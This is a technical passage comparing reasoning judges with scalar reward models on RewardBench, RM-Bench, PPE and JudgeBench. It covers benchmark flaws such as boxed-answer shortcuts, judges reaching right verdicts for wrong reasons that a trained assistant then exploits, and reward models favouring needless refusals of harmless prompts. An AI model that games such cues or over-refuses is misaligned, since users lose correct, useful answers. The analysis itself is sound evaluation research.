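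The test procedure also affects the claim that reasoning judges gain mainly where answers can be checked. With one score per answer, J1-Llama-70B does 14.4 points better on PPE Correctness than on PPE Preference, which seems to fit the claim. The difference falls to 9.7 points with 32 scores per answer, and to 6.6 points for the pairwise version, which compares the answers directly and gives one verdict. The judge's apparent weakness on human preferences is thus partly a result of coarse scores.

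Averaging repeated scores from a judge can also help some categories more than others. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA averaged 32 scores for each of three judges that they had trained on different parts of their preference data. On RM-Bench, accuracy in Code rose by 2.4 to 4.3 points, while accuracy in Chat changed by between −0.9 and +0.3 points. Comparing one of these averaged judges with a scalar model would therefore show a larger advantage for the judge in code than a single run would.

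Voting over 32 verdicts raised pairwise J1-Llama-70B's score on PPE Correctness by only 0.8 points. The pairwise format had no ties to break, and the two responses appeared in the same order for every verdict, so voting could not cancel a bias that the verdicts shared.

Averaging many scores takes a lot of computation. During training, the 8-billion-parameter J1 judges wrote about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a pairwise verdict and 300 to 400 to score a single answer. At that length, 32 scores for each of two answers take 19,000 to 26,000 tokens, roughly 40 to 50 times as many as one pairwise verdict. A scalar model needs about as much computation per answer as a language model uses to generate one token. Wang and colleagues estimate that one run of a generative judge takes more than 100 times as much computation as one run of a scalar model. With 32 samples, the factor is more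 than 3,200. They consider this impractical for reinforcement learning but acceptable for small evaluations.

### Safety items that never reach the judge

Several of the judges on RewardBench 2 are commercial models that testers can reach only through the provider's interface, where filters may block dangerous material. Malik and colleagues note that such filters may have blocked some of their requests in the Safety category. The risk is greatest in this category because three of the four answers in each item comply with the prompt.

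The prompt format matters here too. The ranking prompt puts all four answers in one request, so a single dangerous answer could make the filter block the whole item. With the rating prompt, the filter might let the refusal through and block the other three answers. The result would then depend on how the testers' code treats a missing rating.

Malik and colleagues don't say how many requests were affected. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.6 points below Skywork's model on Safety, a gap of about 39 items. Blocked requests could explain the whole gap only if the filter stopped about that many items that Gemini would otherwise have judged correctly. Anyone with the raw outputs could check this by counting the missing verdicts. Requests don't pass through such a filter when testers run a scalar model or an open-weight judge on their own machines.

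The lower score may still be a fair guide for a developer who plans to use Gemini through the same interface, since the filter would block similar requests. The score is weaker evidence of whether generative judges in general can recognise a harmful answer.

### Answers that give themselves away

Even when testers run both models in the same way, the items can favour one of them. RewardBench's mathematics items have this flaw. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that every chosen answer puts its final result inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box, while every rejected answer puts it under the heading "# Answer". The difference probably arose because Lambert and colleagues took the two kinds of answer from different sources.

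In one item, a triangle is inscribed in a circle with one side as the diameter. The angle at one end of the diameter is 14°, and the task is to find the angle at the other end. The chosen answer gives 76° in a box. The rejected answer wrongly gives the triangle's right angle, 90°, under a heading. A reward model can pick the correct answer based on the box alone, without using any geometry.

To test whether reward models do this, Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. One model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so its preference on at least 22% of the pairs depended on the formatting. The swap was one of 28 edits they made to RewardBench items, none of which should have changed which answer was better. Of the seven scalar models they tested, the one with the best original score lost first place after 18 of the edits.

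Wu and colleagues also tested three generative models and found similar drops. However, they took each model's verdict from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B, without having it write an assessment. The result therefore doesn't show whether the box would also mislead a reasoning judge that worked out the angle first.

Checking the labels wouldn't have exposed this flaw, because the boxed answers are correct. Land and Bikel flagged under 1% of the items in RewardBench's Reasoning category as likely label errors, compared with 10% in Chat Hard. One Chat Hard question is about business etiquette in Japan. The answer labeled correct claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the other gives sensible advice about hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

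Wang and colleagues, citing *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), attribute part of the problem in Chat Hard to the use of GPT-4 to decide some of the labels. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, whether scalar models or judges. Because of this bias, the formatting flaw and top scores above 95%, Wang and colleagues conclude that RewardBench is no longer useful for comparing the best reward models.

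Newer benchmarks also have label problems, and Land and Bikel's estimates of how many vary widely by category. They flagged 1% to 3% of the Math comparisons in RM-Bench, but 32% of its Chat comparisons in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. In those Chat comparisons, the correct answer is very short and the other is detailed but contains a planted error, and the detailed one may still be more useful. They flagged 14% of the comparisons in JudgeBench's Knowledge category, some because of mistakes in MMLU-Pro's answer key.

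Strong judges tend to disagree with wrong labels, so they probably lose more points to these errors in chat than in mathematics. That would make their advantage look more limited to checkable answers than it is. An important exception to the pattern is Precise Instruction Following, where 21% of items are flagged even though a program checks the answers. The program can confirm that an answer obeys the stated rule, but such an answer can still serve the user badly.

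### A checklist

Before comparing a judge's score with a scalar model's:

1. Find out whether the judge's score is for one order, the average of both, or only the pairs it got right in both. Use the average if possible, and look for the share of changed verdicts.
2. Check how the testers scored ties. If they counted ties as failures and report how many there were, add half that share to the judge's accuracy on pairs.
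3. See whether the testers tried several prompts and kept the best result. If so, plan to use the same prompt.
4. Count the texts behind each verdict. Ignore scores from 32 samples unless you would pay for 32 samples.
5. For commercial judges, ask how many Safety items came back without a verdict and how the testers scored them.
6. Don't choose between strong models on the basis of RewardBench's mathematics or Chat Hard scores. On newer benchmarks, compare the gap between the two models with the share of doubtful labels in that category.

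## Mathematics and code

If the claim about checkable answers is right, reasoning judges should have a clear lead in mathematics and code. They do beat most scalar models by a wide margin in mathematics, but in code the result depends on the judge's strength and the benchmark.

### Solving the problem before judging it

The main prompt in *RM-R1* has the judge first label the task "Reasoning" or "Chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, programming and other tasks that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference, while Chat covers open conversation, rewriting and safety questions. The judge writes a rubric only for Chat tasks. For a Reasoning task, it writes its own solution, then quotes or summarises the two candidates, compares each with that solution and names a winner.

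Suppose the prompt asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. Answer A counts 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6 and gives 41. Answer B gives 33. The judge labels the task Reasoning and solves the problem itself. It also finds 25 and 16, but subtracts the 8 multiples of 12, which are in both lists, to get 33. It can then write that A counted eight numbers twice, that B matches the judge's own result, and that B wins.

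A scalar model reads the question with answer A and outputs a number, then does the same with answer B. If A gets 1.9 and B gets 1.6, A is ranked higher, but the scores don't show what went wrong. The network has to do any arithmetic internally, in a single pass, but it is much faster than a generative judge. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) timed both kinds on the same two GPUs. With 7 billion parameters each, a scalar model took 0.015 seconds per item and the RM-R1 judge took 5.1 seconds, about 340 times as long.

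The judge's own mistakes carry over into its verdicts. If it forgets the overlap, it gets 41, sees that A agrees, and picks the wrong answer with a confident explanation. As a rough model, suppose a judge solves a share $s$ of the problems, always judges those correctly, and guesses on the rest:

$$\text{accuracy} = s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

An accuracy of 92% then requires solving 84% of the problems, and an accuracy of 74% requires solving 48%. A real judge's accuracy is sometimes lower than its solve rate implies, because it shares a candidate's mistake, and sometimes higher, because it spots a false step without having a full solution.

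Code fits the procedure less well, because two correct programs may have no lines in common. For example, a prompt might ask for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The judge might sort the distinct values and take the second from the top, while both candidates loop through the list and keep track of the two largest values so far. One candidate doesn't check for repeats. Both return 4 for the list [5, 4, 3], but the faulty one returns 5 instead of 3 for [5, 5, 3]. The judge's own program is correct but doesn't show which candidate is wrong. The judge has to think of a list with a repeated maximum and trace both loops by hand, whereas a test suite that included such a list would catch the error in milliseconds.

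The classification step adds little accuracy. *RM-R1* tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on RewardBench's Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code. The model scored 86.3% before any judge training and 94.4% after reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. Adding rubrics left the score at 94.2%, and having the judge also classify each task and solve the checkable ones raised it to 96.3%, a gain only slightly larger than the sampling margin. The full training method, which also trains the model to imitate judgments written by stronger models, scored 95.2%. RewardBench's mathematics items also have the formatting flaw described earlier, so small differences on them mean little.

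The highest-scoring RM-R1 judges get a much shorter prompt, which asks for an impartial comparison and a verdict. They start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, so they already worked through problems at length before being trained to judge.

### RM-Bench

The table below gives a selection of the Math and Code scores in *RM-R1*. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

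| Model | Kind | Math (529 prompts) | Code (228 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 71.4 | 49.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 65.6 | 56.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | scalar | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 67.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | prompted judge | 73.9 | 63.7 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | reasoning judge | 67.0 | 54.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | reasoning judge | 80.2 | 66.8 |
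| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | reasoning judge | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | reasoning judge | 90.5 | 69.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | reasoning judge | 91.8 | 74.1 |

The best scalar scores, 71.4 in Math and 59.4 in Code, belong to different models, and the model that leads in Math does no better than chance in Code. The largest RM-R1 judge scores 20.4 points higher in Math and 14.7 points higher in Code. Models tend to get the nine comparisons for each prompt right or wrong together, so counting prompts rather than comparisons gives more cautious margins of error, about 4.5 points for Math and 8.5 for Code. Both gaps exceed these margins, though the gap in Code could be as small as 6 points.

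All fifteen scalar models in the full table score between 49 and 60 in Code. They have learned almost nothing that helps distinguish a correct program from a faulty one by the same author.

The 7-billion-parameter judge built on DeepSeek's model beats every scalar model in Math by at least 12 points, although Jiao and colleagues conclude from average scores that reasoning gives reward models clear gains only beyond 14 billion parameters. In Code, the same judge scores 56.2, below Nemotron's 59.4, and only the larger versions beat Nemotron.

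The starting model matters about as much as size. At 32 billion parameters, the judge that started from DeepSeek's model scores 11.6 points higher in Math and 7.3 points higher in Code than the one that started from an ordinary Qwen model. The two judges also differ in prompt and training stages, so the starting model may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is what one would expect if a judge's accuracy depends mostly on whether it can solve the problem.

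Flawed training data may also have held back several of the scalar models in mathematics and code, where RM-R1 leads. RM-R1 was trained partly on a set of 80,000 preference pairs that Skywork had published. *RM-R1* leaves out about 30% of that set, mostly mathematics and code, because the rejected answers in that part always contained a stray formatting marker and the chosen answers never did. A scalar model trained on the full set could learn to detect the marker instead of judging the mathematics. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork's later models, note that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench derive from the same Skywork model or used very similar data.

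### Questions with a short final answer

PPE Correctness gives a more mixed picture. All five of its tasks have automatic checks, so if checkability were what mattered, a reasoning judge should lead on all of them. Whitehouse and colleagues report these scores, with each judge giving one verdict in one order:

| Model | Kind | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | MATH | GPQA (science) | MBPP-Plus (code) | IFEval (instructions) |
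|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | reasoning judge | 79.0 | 86.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-70B | reasoning judge | 78.4 | 81.7 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | prompted judge | 72.1 | 73.1 | 61.2 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | scalar | 68.8 | 73.2 | 56.8 | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 55.0 | 46.2 | 44.7 | 69.1 | 58.3 |

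J1-Llama-70B leads DeepSeek's scalar model by 12.8 points on MATH, 10.2 on MMLU-Pro and 9.1 on GPQA. It leads by only 1.3 points on IFEval and trails by 2.8 on MBPP-Plus. The older Skywork model scores slightly higher than DeepSeek's in code but below chance on MATH.

In the three tasks with large leads, each question has one short final answer, such as a number or the letter of an option. A judge can derive that answer and look for it in the candidates. MBPP-Plus and IFEval use a program to check the answer. The judge has no program to run, so it has to trace code or count words in its own text, which is slow and error-prone. J1's advantage is therefore mostly confined to verifiable tasks where the judge can check the answer itself.

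J1's training data provide another explanation. Of its 22,000 preference pairs, 5,000 use prompts from the MATH dataset, which is also the source of PPE's mathematics questions. The other 17,000 use prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model produced the worse answers for those by altering the user's instruction and responding to the altered version. Any programming requests among them would have taught the judge to spot a reply to the wrong request rather than to find a bug. J1 started from a Llama model, and training raised its score by 12.9 points on MATH and 6.4 on MBPP-Plus. Before that training, the Llama model was level with DeepSeek's scalar model on MATH.

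Voting also helped more in mathematics than in code. With 32 verdicts per pair, the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge rose from 70.0% to 76.6% on MATH and from 53.1% to 54.6% on MBPP-Plus. Voting removes many of a judge's slips if the judge gets a problem right more often than it makes any particular mistake, but it can't supply a test case that the judge never produces.

The scalar model's lead in code is too small to rely on. If each of the five tasks has about a fifth of PPE's 2,555 prompts, the margin of error on that lead is between 2.6 and 5.7 points, depending on how similar the five pairs for each prompt are. J1's lead on MATH is well outside that margin of error, although DeepSeek's own generative judge scored lower than the same scalar model on PPE Correctness.

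### JudgeBench

JudgeBench includes a much stronger scalar model. Liu and colleagues compared Skywork's second generation with general reasoning models used as judges:

| Model | Reasoning (98 pairs) | Math (56 pairs) | Coding (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
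| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 66.3 | 82.1 | 59.5 |

In Math, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 50 of the 56 pairs right and o3-mini at high effort got 49. Liu and colleagues say the scalar model outperformed o3-mini, but a gap of one pair is no evidence of a difference between the models.

In Coding, o3-mini got all 42 pairs right and Skywork's model got 33. Since o3-mini made no errors, it was right on all nine pairs where the two models differed. McNemar's test gives 9 for this split, well above the threshold of 3.84. In Reasoning, which consists of logic puzzles, o3-mini got 88 pairs right and Skywork's model got 74. The number of pairs on which they differed is unknown, but it can't exceed 34, the sum of their errors, and even then the test gives 5.8. o3-mini leads in both categories despite the both-orders rule that Tan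 and colleagues apply to judges.

The two rows for o3-mini differ only in the amount of reasoning. Going from low to high effort gained the model 20 pairs in Reasoning and 7 in Coding, but only about two in Math (4 percentage points). At low effort, it scored lower than Skywork's model in both Reasoning and Math.

The Math scores also look odd because a scalar model with 0.6 billion parameters gets 82.1% on pairs drawn from mathematics competitions, ahead of DeepSeek-R1. It is hard to believe that such a small model solves these problems in one pass. It may instead be detecting features that are common in wrong solutions, such as a hesitant style or a derivation that stops short. Results for the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B also suggest this. In a table compiled by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) for *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, that model scores 83.9% on JudgeBench Math and 59.2%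 on RM-Bench Math. RM-Bench deliberately varies the style of its answers, which would remove many such cues. A tie on JudgeBench Math is therefore weak evidence that scalar models can check mathematics as well as reasoning judges can.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A benchmark gives a judge full credit for a correct verdict even if its explanation is nonsense. Several papers from 2026 also examine the explanations.

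*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge picks the right answer for a wrong reason. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair of answers, then checked whether each judge had identified the same decisive difference. For example, a judge fails the check if its explanation is about style when the reference explanation is about a calculation error. The "spurious correctness" rate is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check.

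RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B, the leader on RM-Bench above, had a spurious rate of 25.0% on pairs from RewardBench 2 and 50.7% on pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of expert human preferences. The version built on an ordinary Qwen model had lower rates, 18.3% and 32.9%, although it is weaker in mathematics and code. GPT-5 with reasoning on had rates of 3.4% and 11.7%. Lai and colleagues observe that reasoning generally lowers the rate, as it does for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate on HelpSteer3 rose from 24.9% to 29.5% with reasoning on. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates in most comparisons, but it was compared with its own explanations.

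These figures cover mixed prompts, so they don't measure how often RM-R1 misjudges the mathematics in a problem. But they show that a long explanation doesn't prove the judge checked anything.

A judge's bad reasons can do more damage in training than in choosing the best of sixteen solutions, where only the verdict matters, because in training the assistant learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter assistant with two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but their spurious rates on HelpSteer3 were 59.0% and 40.0% respectively. Rewards rose in both runs. On a mix of general, science, code and instruction-following tests, the assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The comparison covers only two judges,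 which differ in more than their explanations.

Wang and colleagues compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They broke the experts' written reasons into separate points, asked each judge for five reasons, and counted how many of the experts' points the judge had found, a measure they call rationale consistency. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower. When a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, both models chose the right answer, but o3 checked the lengths while o3-mini praised the emoji.

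A judge can reason well and still score low here. It gets no credit for finding a bug that the expert missed. Some of the expert lists also have six or seven points, so a judge limited to five reasons can't get a full score on them.

The training experiment by Wang and colleagues is more informative because it changes only the reward. One version of each judge received a reward for a correct verdict. The other received that reward multiplied by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts', with more credit for putting the important ones first. A correct verdict with no matching reason therefore received no reward. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, and the judges resorted to remarks such as "the code has a logical error" without saying where. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to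 62%. Training with the combined reward raised consistency to 0.37.

Better reasons also led to better verdicts, more consistently in code than in mathematics:

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench Math | RM-Bench Code | JudgeBench Math | JudgeBench Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 92.6 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 95.7 | 82.2 | 91.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict only | 95.9 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 76.2 |
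| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdict and reasons | 95.5 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 95.2 |

All four code scores rose, but only two of the four mathematics scores did. Most of the gains are within the margin of error. The largest, from 32 to 40 of the 42 coding pairs on JudgeBench, is significant by McNemar's test regardless of how the errors overlap, but the test does not account for its being the most striking of eight comparisons. The pattern makes sense because a judge can often get a mathematics verdict right by comparing final answers, whereas in code it has to find the bug.

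Jiao and colleagues found a related weakness in RRM-32B. They had GPT-4o sort the sentences in its judgments by topic, and on code items only about a quarter of the text dealt with whether the program worked. Their own judge first names a few points to examine and then rereads the answers with those points in mind. Over 75% of its text dealt with implementation and computation. Adding a third or fourth round of rereading lowered its benchmark scores, and they suspect this is because the judge starts to report errors that aren't there.

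The combined reward that Wang and colleagues used depends on reasons written by human experts, which are expensive to collect. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. The method samples several judgments of the same pair and checks whether each explanation is valid and supports its verdict. It then trains the judge to prefer the better-justified judgments, even among those that reach the same correct verdict.

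*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines judges that read arguments from a proposer and a critic before deciding. As a judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss checked the answer itself when it couldn't see whether the two agreed. When it had opening statements from both, it tended to take a shortcut, such as deferring to their agreement, even when its verdict was correct. Wrong rejections instead came from mistakes in the judge's own reasoning, such as deriving a slightly incorrect rule and then rejecting a correct answer for breaking it.

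### How firm the advantage is

Most of the large gaps above are between judges and scalar models from 2024. Skywork's second-generation scalar model, which has 8 billion parameters, scores 92.8% overall on RM-Bench, compared with 83.9% for the largest RM-R1 judge. Liu and colleagues don't break that score down by category, but even with perfect scores in Chat and Safety, the model would need to average at least 85.6% across Math and Code. RM-R1 averages 83.0% across the two. If the categories are weighted by number of prompts, the Skywork model's minimum is 87.4% and RM-R1's average is 86.5%. The Skywork model has therefore at least matched RM-R1 on Math and Code combined, unless it saw some of the test data, which Land and Bikel's analysis of wrong labels doesn't rule out. The best of the 2026 judges, which scores 95.5% in Math and 84.4% in Code, may or may not be ahead of the Skywork model.

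Scores for the same judge can also vary widely between papers. Whitehouse and colleagues report 88.6% on RM-Bench for DeepSeek-R1, while Wang and colleagues list 72.8% for a later release of the same model, including 51.0% in Code. An overall score of 88.6% requires an average of at least 77% across Math and Code, but the scores Wang and colleagues list for those two categories average 63%. The discrepancy seems more likely to come from different prompts or scoring than from a real decline, and it is as large as many of the gaps between judges and scalar models.

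Generative judges are clearly better than ordinary scalar models at judging mathematics. Their lead on RM-Bench and PPE is far larger than chance would explain, and even a 7-billion-parameter judge has this advantage if it was trained from a model that is good at mathematics. The advantage over the best scalar model is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork's model by 12 points on RewardBench 2, but the two kinds of model are level on JudgeBench. A developer who has a strong reasoning model should still prefer it for ranking solutions to new problems, because its accuracy comes from solving them, whereas the small Skywork models show that a scalar model can score highly for other reasons.

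On code, strong reasoning judges have an advantage over scalar reward models, but other judges may not. J1-Llama-70B has no lead on MBPP-Plus, and the smallest RM-R1 judges have none on RM-Bench. The clearest result in favour of judges, o3-mini's perfect score, is based on 42 pairs. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) would allow a much larger comparison, with 1,055 contest problems and separate tasks for writing code, repairing it and writing tests.

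## Safety and refusal

Safety prompts test the claim about checkable answers in a category where a judge can't work out the answer for itself. Whether an assistant should help with a request depends on a policy that somebody has chosen.

### Two errors in one score

A reward model can make two opposite errors in this category. It can prefer an answer that helps with a harmful request, or prefer a refusal of a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. An assistant trained with the reward model learns the same error, so it either gives users dangerous help or turns away people with ordinary questions.

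RM-Bench tests whether reward models favour refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, using 284 harmful prompts and 157 harmless ones. *Patterning in Practice*, by Wang and colleagues, gives "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?" as an example of a harmless prompt. A reward model fails this item if it prefers a response that refuses because of the word "kill". A request for an untraceable way to poison a neighbour would be a harmful prompt, and a reward model would fail it by preferring the response that explains how.

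Most results tables average harmful and harmless prompts together. A reward model that always preferred the refusal would score 64.4% on RM-Bench Safety and 66.2% on RewardBench Safety, where 490 of the 740 prompts call for a refusal. Even a model with a much higher average can make most of its errors on one group. A score of 91.9% on RewardBench Safety means about 60 errors. The model could make all of them by preferring refusals on 24% of the harmless prompts, or by preferring harmful answers on 12% of the harmful ones.

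Wang and colleagues provide a real case. They trained a scalar reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 preference pairs, then retrained it with different weights on the pairs, which they had calculated to make the model rely less on length and formatting. Averaging their results over RM-Bench's three levels of difficulty gives these accuracies:

| RM-Bench score | Original training | After reweighting |
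|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts (refusal is better) | 98.2 | 97.3 |
| Harmless prompts (helpful answer is better) | 87.8 | 72.2 |
| Safety, both groups together | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| All categories | 66.9 | 66.4 |

The overall score barely changed and the Safety score fell by 6 points, but accuracy on harmless prompts fell by nearly 16 points. Accuracy fell most where the helpful answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the refusal, from 96.3% to 52.2%, about the same as guessing.

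Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The reweighting, which was meant to stop the model from rewarding length, had cut the average weight of these pairs to about a quarter of normal and reversed the labels on 27% of them. This taught the model to reward short refusals. Restoring the normal weight eliminated about two-thirds of the loss on harmless prompts.

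When the refusal was the longer or more formatted answer to a harmless prompt, the original model chose correctly only 74.9% of the time. A reward model's tendency to favor unnecessary refusals can therefore depend on how the refusal is written as well as on the request.

### Scores on three benchmarks

None of the scores below separates the two errors. The scores for DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and J1 come from Whitehouse and colleagues, who tested one random order of the answers. The others come from *RM-R1*.

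| Model | Kind | RewardBench Safety (740 pairs) | RM-Bench Safety (441 prompts) | RMB harmlessness (7,064 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 93.6 | 94.8 | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 91.9 | 91.9 | 72.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 90.8 | 95.7 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 86.6 | 91.7 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | prompted judge | 87.9 | 91.3 | 66.1 |
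| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | prompted judge | 81.6 | 64.4 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted, reasons by default | 86.4 | – | – |
| o1-mini | prompted, reasons by default | 80.9 | – | – |
| J1-Llama-70B | trained reasoning judge | 91.9 | – | – |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | trained reasoning judge | 91.9 | 93.9 | 80.9 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | trained reasoning judge | 91.1 | 95.4 | 77.1 |

On RewardBench, the scalar models score higher than every prompted judge, including the two that reason at length by default. DeepSeek-R1 is 7.2 points behind INF-ORM and o1-mini is 12.7 behind, with a margin of error of about 3 points. These two judges score 97.4% and 94.2% in the same benchmark's Reasoning category, so weak reasoning does not explain the gap. The scalar models' lead over prompted judges is similar on RewardBench 2, although content filters may have lowered some commercial judges'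 scores there.

Trained judges nearly close the gap with scalar models. J1-Llama-70B scores 1.7 points below INF-ORM, a difference within the margin of error. On RM-Bench, the larger RM-R1 judge built on DeepSeek's model trails the best scalar model by 0.3 points, or about one prompt. Scalar models can also do poorly; SteerLM-RM-70B scores only 51.2% on RM-Bench Safety.

Training the J1 models to reason about their verdicts improved their scores more on Safety than on Reasoning, the category made up of mathematics and code. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B scored 77.6% on Safety and 89.6% on Reasoning, and training raised those scores by 14.3 and 5.3 points. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 21.2 points on Safety and 9.2 on Reasoning. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about checkable answers, under which Reasoning should have gained more.

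Safety improved more than Reasoning partly because Reasoning had less room to improve. But in the larger model, training removed 64% of the Safety errors and 51% of the Reasoning errors, so Safety also improved more relative to its starting errors. A more serious problem is that Whitehouse and colleagues chose which version of each judge to keep by its overall RewardBench accuracy, which favours versions that happen to do well on these items. The training also rewarded correct verdicts, so some of the gain may come from learning what counts as a better answer on benchmarks rather than from the reasoning itself.

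Skill in mathematics doesn't carry over to safety. Of the two 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges, the one built on DeepSeek's model scores 16.9 points higher on RM-Bench Math but 7.3 points lower on RM-Bench Safety (85.3% against 92.6%). It is also behind on the other two safety tests. At 32 billion parameters, each version is ahead on at least one test.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 64.4% on RM-Bench Safety is the score a judge would get by always preferring the refusal. This could be a coincidence, because a judge that was right on 64.4% of both groups of prompts would get the same average. The test procedure may also have been at fault, since *RM-R1* gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61.0% on RM-Bench overall, while Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork's later models, list 74.5%. Separate scores for the 284 prompts that should be refused and the 157 that should be answered would show whether the judge was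 always preferring the refusal.

*RM-R1* and Whitehouse and colleagues also report different RewardBench scores for GPT-4o. *RM-R1* lists 86.6% for Safety and 88.1% for Reasoning, and Whitehouse and colleagues list the reverse. One of them presumably swapped the columns, but GPT-4o scores below all the trained judges in the table with either number.

### The Qwen3 experiment

Comparisons between J1, DeepSeek-R1 and INF-ORM mix differences in reasoning with differences in size, training data and starting model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a matched comparison using three small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These models' long reasoning ("thinking") can be turned on or off, so the same model can judge the same prompt both ways. The models judged every pair of responses in RewardBench in both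 orders.

Jayarao and colleagues also tried to help the judge without turning thinking on. They gave it up to seven labelled example pairs, a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a written rubric, and in a separate test they combined several verdicts into one. The Safety results were as follows:

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, thinking off | 47.8 | 71.6 | 84.2 |
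| Plain prompt, thinking on | 48.1 | 71.7 | 87.7 |
| Several verdicts combined, thinking off | 48.4 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Reference answer, thinking off | 49.7 | 67.9 | 90.0 |
| Seven labelled examples, thinking off | 58.0 | 79.8 | 91.7 |
| Rubric, thinking off | 44.0 | 84.5 | 95.3 |

At 4 billion parameters, thinking raised the Safety score by 3.5 points and the rubric raised it by about 11. At 1.7 billion, thinking raised it by 0.1 points and the rubric by 12.9. On Safety items, the 4-billion-parameter judge used 1.26 times as much computation with the rubric as with the plain prompt, compared with 1.50 times with thinking and 7.6 times with seven examples.

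Across all four RewardBench categories, the changes from the plain prompt look very different (in percentage points):

| Category | Thinking: 0.6B | Thinking: 1.7B | Thinking: 4B | Rubric: 0.6B | Rubric: 1.7B | Rubric: 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +18.8 | +21.1 | +19.0 | +0.2 | −2.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety | +0.3 | +0.1 | +3.5 | −3.8 | +12.9 | +11.1 |
| Chat Hard | +2.1 | +13.5 | +18.7 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +8.8 |
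| Chat | +19.1 | +6.6 | +1.0 | +7.0 | +0.8 | −2.0 |

In Reasoning, thinking adds about 20 points at every size and the rubric adds almost nothing. In Safety, the rubric helps the two larger models more than thinking does. This fits the claim that thinking helps more when answers can be checked. But Chat Hard has no answer key either, and at 4 billion parameters thinking adds nearly as much there as in Reasoning. Something more specific than the lack of an answer key must explain why thinking helps so little in Safety.

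The 3.5-point gain at 4 billion parameters is small but probably not due to chance. Thinking corrected 6.15% of the Safety verdicts and made 2.70% wrong that had been right. The judge evaluated each pair in both orders, but even counting each pair only once gives about 46 corrections and 20 new errors, a clearly significant difference under McNemar's test. In Reasoning, thinking corrected 16.58% of verdicts and introduced errors in 1.72%.

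Thinking also made the Safety verdicts more consistent. On a sample of RewardBench items, the share of Safety verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped rose from 88.9% without thinking to 93.4% with it. When Jayarao and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, consistency was 90.3% without thinking and 93.7% with it. Thinking thus makes a judge somewhat harder to sway with irrelevant information, even if it doesn't make the judge much better at deciding what to refuse.

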